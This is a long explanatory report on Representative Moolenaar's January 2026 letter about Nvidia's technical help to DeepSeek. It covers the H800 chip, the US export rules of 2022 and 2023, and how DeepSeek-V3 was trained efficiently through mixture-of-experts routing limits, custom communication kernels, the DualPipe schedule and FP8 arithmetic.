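# Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek on H800 chips, as described in Representative Moolenaar's January 2026 letter

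## The H800 chip and the export rules, 2022 to 2023

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the American chip maker Nvidia and DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) developer. Moolenaar states that Nvidia's records show its staff helping DeepSeek train AI models efficiently on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). The records are public only through the letter and press reports. Both phrases that Moolenaar quotes from them as evidence of this help also appear word for word in a technical report DeepSeek published in December 2024. Moolenaar does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He writes that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving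 of standard technical support".

Nvidia designed the H800 to fall outside a US export rule of October 2022, and a second rule ended its sale to China a year later. The chip's limitations partly determine what outside engineers could add to DeepSeek's work.

### GPUs and the links between them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs for drawing images in video games. They also suit AI, because training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers measure this work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. According to the letter, training DeepSeek-V3, the model at issue, took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would keep a single chip busy for about 318 years. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, reports that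 the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which could do that much work in about eight weeks.

Memory is another reason to use many chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 1,340 gigabytes. A chip of this class holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill seventeen chips, and training also has to store much other working data.

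Each chip that shares a model in this way holds part of the model or handles part of the text, and at every step it needs results from other chips before it can continue. DeepSeek-V3 requires particularly heavy communication between chips because it is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many small networks ("experts"), only a few of which process each token (a word or piece of a word). A chip often has to send a token to the chips that hold the right experts and wait for the results.

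DeepSeek's H800s sit in nodes, servers with eight GPUs each, so 2,048 chips make 256 nodes. GPUs within a node exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection. GPUs in different nodes use InfiniBand, a slower network that can span a whole data centre. For DeepSeek's machines, Zhao and colleagues put the bandwidth in each direction at 200 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 50 over InfiniBand, of which about 160 and 40 are achievable in practice.

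Zhao and colleagues calculate how long one exchange between experts takes at two link speeds. A chip handles 32 tokens, and each token goes to nine experts. A token's data consist of roughly 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, so the chip has about 6 megabytes to move. That takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, and less than 7 microseconds at 900 gigabytes per second, the one-way speed inside a later Nvidia system. The example is about running a finished model, but training involves the same kind of exchange in layer after layer of the model. The chip sits idle during an exchange unless it has other calculations to do.

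### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China. It wanted to limit China's use of such chips in weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The requirement took effect on 21 October. The bureau would review most applications under a presumption of denial, so the requirement came close to a ban.

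The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets two thresholds, and the rule covered a chip only if it reached both of them:

- **Link speed:** the chip can exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, adding up both directions and all connections except those to its working memory.
- **Arithmetic:** the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, comes to 4,800 or more.

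A chip scores exactly 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau based the score on the highest speed the manufacturer advertised.

Nvidia's two leading AI chips reached both thresholds. The older A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 performs about 990 trillion, for a score of about 15,800, and its links run at 900. Nvidia had some warning. At a public briefing on the rule, a questioner referred to letters from a few weeks earlier in which the bureau had required licences for both chips. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) records that she declined to comment on whether the bureau had sent such letters and said that the October rule now applied.

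The link-speed test made technical sense because slower transfer between chips means longer training, as Reuters explained in *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China's export ban* (Free Malaysia Today, 2023). But the rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a designer could keep a chip's full computing speed and avoid the rule by slowing only its links.

### What Nvidia changed

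Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply with the export rules. In November 2022 it began selling the A800, a version of the A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had adapted the H100 in the same way and that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the new chip, the H800, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. A spokesperson would not tell Reuters how the H800 differed from the H100, saying only that the 800 series was "fully compliant with export control regulations".

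Published figures for the speed of the H800's links differ. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that Nvidia had cut the transfer rate to about half, and Data Center Dynamics put it at around 300 gigabytes per second. That is half of the 600 that Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists as the NVLink speed for the PCIe version of the chip, a card that plugs into a standard server slot. DeepSeek used the SXM version, which mounts directly on the server's board and has faster links. Zhao and colleagues report a cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second for this version. Their figure is better because they worked with about two thousand of these chips and the datasheet confirms the original speed of 900.

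Zhao and colleagues mention one other reduction, in 64-bit arithmetic, and otherwise describe the H800 as similar to the H100, so the table uses the H100's remaining figures for the H800. Nvidia advertises speeds for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that are twice those shown here because it assumes that half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Neither the export rule's calculation nor the table uses that assumption.

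| | H100 (SXM) | H800 (SXM) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | about 990 | same |
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | about 1,980 | same |
| 64-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 34 to 67 | reduced |
| Memory | 80 GB | same |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | same |
| NVLink, both directions together | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Arithmetic score (2022 threshold: 4,800) | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
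| Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule | yes | no |

The reduction at 64 bits matters little for AI, because developers train language models mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for physical simulations. A likely reason for the cut is that another part of the October 2022 rule restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers. Kendler gave the threshold as 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits within a certain physical volume. By the higher of the datasheet's two figures, 2,048 H100s would reach about 137 petaflops.

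The H800 was therefore short of communication bandwidth, not computing power. An H100 can perform about 1,100 16-bit operations for every byte it can move over NVLink, while an H800 can perform nearly 2,500. A program that keeps an H100's arithmetic units and links equally busy would leave an H800's arithmetic units waiting for data more than half the time. Software can recover much of that time by sending less data or by sending it while the chip is calculating something else.

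Nvidia's cut also applied only to the links inside a node. Traffic between nodes runs over InfiniBand through separate network cards, and DeepSeek gave each node eight of them, one per GPU, partly to make up for the slower NVLink. With the same cards, a cluster of H100s would have had the same 50 gigabytes per second between nodes. The H800 is therefore less of a handicap than its halved NVLink bandwidth suggests for a job spread over 256 nodes, where much of the waiting comes from InfiniBand.

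### The October 2023 rule

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that certain chips outside the earlier controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule, announced on 17 October 2023, dropped the test of link speed. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that this was the parameter Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. They also described such chips as "legally developed", meaning that Nvidia had complied with the rule in force at the time.

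The bureau kept the arithmetic score but renamed it "total processing performance". A chip for data centres needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, whatever the speed of its links. The H800 scores more than three times that. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 also needed a licence if it had 5.92 points or more per square millimetre. The bureau meant this second criterion to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into a system as powerful as the chips it had restricted. Nvidia (2023) listed the H800 among the affected products in a filing to its investors on the day the bureau announced the rules. CSET expected the bureau to deny most licence applications for chips of this class going to China.

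The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but H800 sales stopped sooner, seven months after Nvidia first confirmed that the chip existed. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on several of its chips, including the H800, applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and had been trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the November deadline.

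The rule required a licence to export a chip to China or transfer it within the country. Companies could keep and use the chips they already had, including H800s. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on their stocks of imported chips, at least in the short term.

### How DeepSeek got its H800s

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng, one of the fund's founders, set up DeepSeek in 2023, and High-Flyer owns it. Jiang reports in *DeepSeek paper offers new details on how it used 2,048 Nvidia chips*, a South China Morning Post article from May 2025, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the United States banned their export. If so, the chip rules did not prohibit the purchases, because the H800 fell below the thresholds until 23 October 2023. DeepSeek itself was not barred from buying the chips either, since Moolenaar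 writes that the company "was not on any U.S. blacklist" when Nvidia worked with it.

The size of the cluster fits this account. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the number to just over two thousand. They do not specify which policies they mean, but a buyer whose supply stopped in October 2023 would have faced such a limit. The figure covers only the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, so it is weak evidence of how many chips the company and its parent owned in total.

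In the letter, Moolenaar also asserts that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing his committee's April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The phrase is ambiguous because the H800 was itself restricted by then. It could describe H800s that DeepSeek had bought lawfully in 2023, or chips such as the H100 that Nvidia could not lawfully have sold it without a licence. Moolenaar's description of V3 as a success on "export-controlled chips" also fails to distinguish between the periods before and after the H800 was restricted. It is accurate for 2024, the year the Nvidia records cover according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, but not for the months in which Nvidia was selling the H800 in China.

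Any other chips that DeepSeek may have obtained unlawfully would matter to the account of V3's training only if DeepSeek used them for that model. DeepSeek's publications name only the H800 for the training run. The Nvidia records also name it, in the sentence that Moolenaar quotes, but the same sentence appears in DeepSeek's technical report, so it is not independent confirmation.

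## How DeepSeek-V3 was designed around slow links between chips, 2024

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), or the V3 report, DeepSeek attributes the low cost of training V3 to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", one of the two phrases that Moolenaar quotes from Nvidia's records. Co-design means choosing the model, the training software and the use of the hardware to suit one another. Part of it was training with 8-bit numbers. Most of the rest dealt with communication between chips, because they had to exchange so much data that this took about as long as the calculations.

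### Many small experts

V3 is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which passes through 61 layers in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself and contains most of the parameters. The first three layers each have one ordinary feed-forward network. The other 58 each have 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token, and the model picks 8 of the other 256, called routed experts, for each token.

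A component called the router makes this choice by giving each routed expert a score between 0 and 1 for the token. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. DeepSeek had worked with small experts of this kind since the paper *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024).

Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the routed experts together account for roughly 654 billion of V3's 671 billion. Each token uses only 37 billion, so the model takes little compute to train for its size. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute at 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for Qwen-72B, which has about a ninth of V3's parameters but uses all of them for every token.

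Two other features of the architecture have little to do with the links between chips. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when people use the finished model. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one.

### Why communication took as long as computation

DeepSeek divided its 2,048 GPUs into 16 groups and split the model's layers among them, with each group passing its results to the next (pipeline parallelism). Within each layer, it spread the 256 routed experts over 64 GPUs in 8 nodes, four to a GPU (expert parallelism).

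After the attention part of a layer, each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts (dispatch). The results must come back (combine) before the next layer can begin. Nvidia engineers count 116 of these transfers in one forward pass through V3 in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's own training software. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter during training, doubles that number. Small experts add to the difficulty because each finishes its calculation quickly, leaving little work to do while data are in transit.

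The V3 report gives the resulting ratio of computation to communication as roughly 1:1, so a chip that waited for every transfer would be idle about half the time. The Nvidia engineers later found that communication took a similar share of V3's training time on H100s, 40 to 60 percent, before they optimised it. *DisagMoE* (2026), a paper on training software for such models, reports that the share rose from 22 percent on a single node to nearly 78 percent on eight. Its tests used a different DeepSeek model and other software, so the increase with the number of nodes is more informative than the exact percentages.

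According to Nvidia's figure, communication took about half the time even on the H100, which has the full NVLink speed that Nvidia cut for the H800. The main obstacle was therefore InfiniBand, which the export rules on chips had not changed.

DeepSeek reduced both total communication time and exposed communication time, during which a chip has nothing else to do. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two.

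### At most four nodes per token

Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different nodes, but DeepSeek allowed at most four. Each node holds 32 of a layer's routed experts. For every token, the software adds up the two highest expert scores in each node, keeps the four nodes with the highest sums, and selects the eight experts from those nodes. V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, had a similar limit on the number of devices each token could use.

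Under the rule, a token may miss an expert with a high score if the other experts in the same node score badly. DeepSeek accepted this restriction on the model to reduce network traffic.

The second saving comes from how the data travel. Several of a token's experts are often in the same node. Zhao and colleagues explain that the token then crosses InfiniBand once and spreads over NVLink to the right GPUs inside the node. The traffic on InfiniBand therefore depends on how many nodes receive the token rather than how many experts do.

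A short calculation shows the size of the effect. In 8-bit format, a token's 7,168 values take up 7,168 bytes, and InfiniBand carries 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU:

- **Four nodes:** 4 × 7,168 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s = about 0.57 microseconds per layer
- **Eight nodes:** 8 × 7,168 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s = about 1.15 microseconds per layer

For a training sequence of 4,096 tokens, that is 2.3 milliseconds per layer instead of 4.7.

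The calculation covers only the outward trip. Results come back as 16-bit numbers, which take twice as long. The calculation also assumes the full 50 gigabytes per second, although only about 40 is achievable, and ignores the fixed delay of each message and the whole backward pass. It overstates the time in one respect, because a token needs no InfiniBand to reach experts in its own node. The eight-node figure is also a worst case. If the router picked experts at random, a token's eight experts would lie in 5.3 different nodes on average, so the limit would save roughly a quarter or a third of the average traffic rather than half.

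The same numbers allow a rough check of the 1:1 ratio. The outward and return trips together take about 1.7 microseconds per token per layer. V3 needs 250 billion operations per token, about a third of them in the forward pass, or 1.4 billion per layer. An H800 running at its full 16-bit speed would do these in 1.4 microseconds. Real programs run below full speed, but 8-bit arithmetic is up to twice as fast, so the two times are close enough to support DeepSeek's statement.

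### Programs that move the data

DeepSeek connected the InfiniBand cards of its GPUs as eight separate networks. The first GPU of every node belongs to one network, the second GPU to another, and so on. A token on the third GPU of its node therefore travels to the third GPU of the target node, which passes it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the experts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this arrangement costs about $4,390 per connected GPU, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. In their tests, V3 trained at practically the same speed on this design as on a single connected network.

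NVLink has to forward tokens at least as fast as InfiniBand delivers them. The V3 report gives NVLink's speed as 160 gigabytes per second, 3.2 times that of InfiniBand. In the time InfiniBand takes to bring one copy of a token from another node, NVLink can deliver 3.2 copies within the node. V3 needs an average of two copies per node when a token's eight experts are spread over four nodes. DeepSeek calculated that the model could use up to 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2, rounded up) without increasing communication time.

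That ratio compares NVLink's achievable speed with InfiniBand's nominal speed. Zhao and colleagues later used the same measure for both links and got a ratio of 4:1. By either ratio, NVLink had spare capacity for this traffic, even after Nvidia had cut its speed.

Moving data in this pattern takes a good deal of processing. The GPUs have to prepare messages, read what arrives, pass it to the right GPU and, on the way back, add up the results from a node's experts so that only one list of numbers returns over InfiniBand. An H800 does this work on its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the same 132 units that do the arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote its own communication kernels, small programs that each run one operation on a GPU, and found that 20 SMs were enough to use the full bandwidth of both links.

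The kernels divide the 20 SMs into ten channels. In each channel, separate groups of threads send data over InfiniBand, forward arriving data to NVLink, and receive data from NVLink. The number of groups on each task changes with the workload. Thread groups also send the results back along the reverse route, adding them up along the way.

DeepSeek also used custom instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language. Programmers usually write GPU code in a higher-level language, which Nvidia's compiler translates into PTX. DeepSeek's engineers worked at this lower level because the communication kernels run on the same chip as the calculations. All SMs share a store of fast memory, the L2 cache, and the data that the communication kernels move can push out data that the other 112 SMs need. According to the V3 report, the custom instructions, together with automatic tuning of how much data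 the kernels send at a time, greatly reduced this interference.

However, reserving the 20 SMs took 15 percent of the chip away from computation. In Nvidia's later tests with V3, this lowered the efficiency of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training, by roughly 20 percent. DeepSeek considered the arrangement wasteful and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

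DeepSeek later released its communication kernels as DeepEP, and Nvidia's software uses them for training V3 on H100s. Nvidia has also developed its own kernels, which likewise avoid sending a token to the same node more than once. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that Nvidia's kernels took 4.6 milliseconds for a dispatch among 64 H100s, compared with 9.2 for a standard routine. The comparison gives an idea of how much time such kernels can save, though it did not include DeepSeek's.

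### Keeping the experts equally busy

These savings help little if some experts receive far more tokens than others, because the 64 GPUs that share a layer's experts have to wait for the slowest one. If one GPU receives 50 percent more tokens than the average, a GPU with an average load is idle for a third of the time spent on the experts' calculations. Uneven use can also get worse during training, because an expert that receives few tokens learns little, and the router then sends it even fewer.

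Developers usually prevent this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that they add to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty interferes with training the model to predict text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a DeepSeek paper from August 2024, explains that a small penalty leaves the load uneven and a large one makes the model worse.

In V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on the alternative from that paper. Every routed expert has a bias, a number that the software adds to the expert's score when selecting the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underloaded expert by the same amount. Suppose a popular expert scores 0.60 for a token and a less popular one scores 0.59. A bias of −0.02 lowers the popular expert's score to 0.58, so the software selects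 the other expert instead.

The layer uses the bias only to select experts. It weights the selected experts' outputs by their original scores when adding them up, so the bias does not distort their combined output. The bias is also not part of the quantity that the model is trained to minimise, but it still affects training because it somewhat changes which experts are selected.

DeepSeek kept a very small auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text sequence. It stopped adjusting the biases for the last 500 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens.

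The load stayed even enough that DeepSeek did not have to drop any tokens. Some other systems reserve a fixed number of places for each expert and let surplus tokens skip that expert. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, this can make a model behave differently in training than in use.

### Calculating while data are in transit

Limited routing and better kernels reduced communication, but much of it remained. DeepSeek ran most of the rest at the same time as computation, using a schedule called DualPipe that sets what each GPU does at each moment.

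In a 16-stage pipeline, the second stage cannot start until the first produces output. Developers therefore split each training batch into micro-batches and feed them in one after another. The last stage is still idle at the beginning, and similar gaps occur at the end, when the backward pass runs in the opposite direction. Engineers call this idle time the bubble.

The older schedule 1F1B ("one forward, one backward") has each stage alternate between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for another. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) introduced an improvement that DeepSeek drew on. A backward pass consists of two calculations. One produces the result the preceding stage needs, and the other works out the changes to the stage's own parameters. No other stage needs the second result right away, so the software can postpone that calculation until the stage would otherwise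 be idle. One of the paper's schedules uses this method to cut the bubble to a third of its size under 1F1B.

DualPipe uses the same division and hides communication time by pairing the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another on the same GPU. Each pass consists of attention, dispatch, the experts' calculations and combine. DeepSeek arranged these steps so that one micro-batch's data travels while the GPU calculates for the other, and its engineers adjusted by hand how many SMs worked on communication and how many on computation. Because the two took about the same time, they could mostly overlap.

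DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends at once so that forward and backward passes are available to pair. The first group of GPUs therefore holds both the first and the last stage of the model, the second group holds the second and the second-to-last, and so on. This requires two copies of all parameters in the pipeline. DeepSeek judged the extra memory use acceptable because expert parallelism leaves only four of a layer's routed experts on each GPU.

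The V3 report gives formulas for the bubble under three schedules. In the table, F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, and B is the time for a full backward pass. W is the part of B spent on the stage's own parameters, and F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The example assumes 16 stages, with F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3.

| Schedule | Formula for idle time | Idle time in the example |
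|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (stages − 1) × (F + B) | 15 × 3 = 45 |
| ZB1P (from *Zero Bubble*) | (stages − 1) × (F + B − 2W) | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| DualPipe | (stages ÷ 2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W) | 7 × 2 = 14 |

DualPipe is barely better than ZB1P in this example, but the example leaves out the communication between experts, which DualPipe was designed to hide. At a ratio of 1:1, the three units of calculation for each micro-batch come with about three units of communication. Hiding all of that communication behind calculation would cut the time per micro-batch at each stage from about six units to three. This saving recurs with every micro-batch, whereas the bubble occurs once per training step. The example also assumes that all stages take equally long and leaves out the memory for the second copy of the parameters.

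Zhao and colleagues report that a training step on the real cluster took 19.9 seconds, including 2.06 seconds of bubble, so DeepSeek's GPUs still spent about a tenth of their time waiting for the pipeline.

It is harder to tell from DeepSeek's publications how much communication DualPipe hid. The V3 report states that the overlap was nearly complete. In 2025 the company released recordings of the schedule running (its *profile data*), but it made them with artificially even routing and without the traffic between pipeline stages. Nvidia's later tests are better evidence that the method works. Its engineers built an equivalent overlap into the simpler 1F1B schedule and trained V3 on H100s. Communication had taken 30 to 40 percent of the time even with DeepSeek's kernels, and the overlap reduced that to under 5 percent.

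DualPipe's two-way feed turned out to be unnecessary. In February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released the code, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the two halves of the pipeline mirror each other. A schedule with only one half keeps almost all the advantages and needs only one copy of the parameters. It doubles the traffic between pipeline stages, but that traffic is small compared with the traffic between experts. DeepSeek adopted the change under the name DualPipeV.

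### What the slower NVLink changed

One decision that traces back to the export rules was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek did this because of the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. Many developers use tensor parallelism to split individual matrix multiplications across several GPUs in a node. The GPUs then have to combine partial results within every layer, which puts a heavy load on NVLink.

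Tensor parallelism also saves memory, so training without it meant DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. The training software discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass. It also used CPU memory to store a running average of the model's parameters, which DeepSeek used for early estimates of the model's final quality. For comparison, Nvidia's 2026 configuration for V3 on H100s splits the parts of the model outside the experts across two GPUs.

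The H800's slower NVLink does not seem to have slowed V3 much once DeepSeek had adapted the model and software to it. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per chip per second. In 2026, Nvidia reached 1,412 with 1,024 H100s, using general-purpose software and DeepSeek's communication kernels. The two runs differed in cluster and batch size, and Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly, so the 9 percent gap does not show that DeepSeek's software was better.

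Newer hardware removes much of the problem. Nvidia's GB200 system connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, so all 64 GPUs that share V3's experts fit inside one fast network, and Nvidia's engineers did not overlap communication with computation there. DeepSeek has also changed its approach, reporting in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it kept the biases for load balancing but removed the limit on the number of nodes. It also merged communication and expert calculations into a single kernel after finding that communication in V4's expert layers takes less time than computation.

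### What "co-design" covered

Most of the measures fit clearly into one of three categories (algorithms, frameworks or hardware), though DeepSeek did not assign each one itself. "Algorithms" refers to the model and how it learns, and "frameworks" to the software that organises training across many chips. "Hardware" refers to how DeepSeek chose to connect and program existing machines, as nobody designed a chip for V3.

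| Measure | Belongs to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| At most four nodes per token | Algorithm | Less traffic over InfiniBand |
| Biases for load balancing | Algorithm | Less waiting for the busiest GPU |
| DualPipe | Framework | Calculation during communication |
| No tensor parallelism | Framework | Less traffic over NVLink |
| One copy per node, then NVLink | Hardware use | No duplicate traffic over InfiniBand |
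| 20 SMs and custom PTX instructions | Hardware use | Full use of both links, less interference with calculations |
| Eight separate InfiniBand networks | Hardware use | Cheaper connections between nodes |

The measures are co-designed in the sense that they depend on each other. The four-node limit is a rule in the model, but it makes sense only because each node holds 32 experts and NVLink is several times faster than InfiniBand. The V3 report describes the communication kernels as "codesigned with the MoE gating algorithm and the network topology of our cluster" (MoE stands for mixture of experts, and the gating algorithm is how the router chooses experts). DualPipe needs kernels that leave most of the SMs free for calculation.

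The phrase about co-design in the same report begins with "our", meaning DeepSeek's. Moolenaar's letter for the House Select Committee on China uses the phrase without "our" in a sentence about gains that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek achieve. The phrase is too broad to show what such help consisted of, since it could cover anything from advising on a single kernel to helping plan the whole training system.

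The wording also spread beyond the two companies. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, published in March 2025, has a section titled "Co-design of Algorithms, Frameworks and Hardware". The section's opening sentence also includes the 2.788 million GPU-hours from Moolenaar's other quotation, and the review cites the V3 report as its source. Anyone summarising that report, at Nvidia or elsewhere, could easily have used the same two phrases.

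## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained in 8-bit numbers, 2024

The other large part of DeepSeek's co-design was running most of the multiplications in V3's training in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Developers usually train language models in BF16, which has 16 bits. Zhao and colleagues write that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time. The method depends on how Nvidia's chips round and add numbers, so it is a natural place to look for signs of Nvidia's help.

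### What 8 bits save

An H800 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the multiplications in training combine activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) with weights (the parameters). Each weight matrix needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The two in the backward pass produce gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation or weight would affect the model's error. DeepSeek ran all three multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

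The format also saves memory, because the software must store many activations from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. It saves less on the parameters, since DeepSeek also kept a 32-bit master copy of every weight. FP8 also halves the data sent between chips to the experts.

### Range, rounding and outliers

An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, and the two FP8 variants spread them differently. E4M3 has one sign bit, four exponent bits that set the number's size, and three mantissa bits that set its digits. It has eight steps between 1 and 2 (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on), whereas BF16 has 128. E5M2 moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent, which gives it a wider range but only four steps between 1 and 2. The limits in the table come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025).

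| Format | Steps between 1 and 2 | Smallest number at full precision | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 8 | 0.016 | 448 |
| E5M2 | 4 | 0.00006 | 57,344 |
| BF16 | 128 | about 10⁻³⁸ | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

To fit data into the narrow range of an 8-bit format, software multiplies the values by a scale before rounding and divides by it afterwards. The scale is usually the format's maximum divided by the largest absolute value in the data, according to *FP8 Blockwise Scaling*, a page of Nvidia's software manual. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single very large value (an outlier) determines the scale for all the others.

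Suppose a matrix contains the values 0.008, 0.012, 0.025 and 0.040, and somewhere else an outlier of 4,480. The shared scale in E4M3 is 448 ÷ 4,480 = 0.1, which turns 0.012 into 0.0012. Near zero, E4M3 can represent only multiples of about 0.00195, so the software rounds 0.0012 up to 0.00195. Dividing by the scale gives 0.0195, an error of more than 60 percent. If the four values have a scale of their own, it is 448 ÷ 0.040 = 11,200, and they survive almost intact:

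| Original value | Sharing a scale with 4,480 | With a separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0 | 0.0079 |
| 0.012 | 0.0195 | 0.0114 |
| 0.025 | 0.0195 | 0.0257 |
| 0.040 | 0.0391 | 0.0400 |

The outlier in this example is extreme, since E4M3 begins to lose precision only when the largest value is about 28,700 times the smallest one that matters. Below that ratio, rounding changes a number by at most about 6 percent.

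### Scaling in small groups

DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. For activations, a group is 128 consecutive values belonging to one token (1×128), so a token's 7,168 values have 56 scales. For weights, a group is a 128×128 block. A training sequence of 4,096 tokens has about 29 million activations at the input of a layer. If they all shared one scale, an outlier could make any of the others less accurate, but with DeepSeek's groups it can affect only the 127 other values in its group.

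A 32-bit scale for every 128 one-byte activations adds only about 3 percent to the data. DeepSeek calculated every scale from the current data, so its software also had to find the largest value in each group before converting the numbers. Some earlier systems avoided this step by estimating the scale from maximums in previous training steps. Nvidia's *Floating-Point 8*, an introduction to the format, warns that a brief spike can distort this history of maximums and even make training fail.

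Small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 throughout. Earlier FP8 systems used it in the forward pass but switched to E5M2 for the backward pass, where gradients vary more widely in size. Numbers within a group of 128 usually differ less in size than those in a whole matrix, so DeepSeek could give up E5M2's extra range and keep E4M3's finer steps.

### Sums that keep only 14 bits

Rounding the inputs is only one source of error. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, and the number of products is called the inner dimension. For example, the first multiplications a V3 expert does on a token have an inner dimension of 7,168. The chip does them on tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, which output the results as 32-bit numbers.

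DeepSeek found that the H800 adds FP8 products less precisely than the 32-bit format of the results suggests. According to the V3 report, the chip's tensor cores take the products 32 at a time, shift them to line up with the largest, and add only about the highest 14 bits of each. The running total is also limited to about 14 bits, compared with 24 in a true 32-bit sum. In a preliminary test that multiplied two random matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, the largest relative error was nearly 2 percent.

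If the running total has reached 16,384 and every further product equals 1, a 14-bit sum stops growing. The next number the chip can represent with 14 bits is 16,386, and the chip cuts off the bits that do not fit instead of rounding them, so each 1 becomes 0. A 32-bit sum would get stuck only at about 16.8 million.

Others have confirmed the finding on the H100, which has the same basic design. *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought*, an article by the AI software project PyTorch, reports that setting the last ten of the 23 stored mantissa bits in the tensor cores' results to zero changed nothing, so only 13 carried information. Zhao and colleagues also give 13, and the V3 report's 14 includes a leading bit that the format implies but does not store. Khattak and Mikaitis, of the University of Leeds, got the same result by adding chosen small numbers to 1 and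 checking which ones left the sum unchanged.

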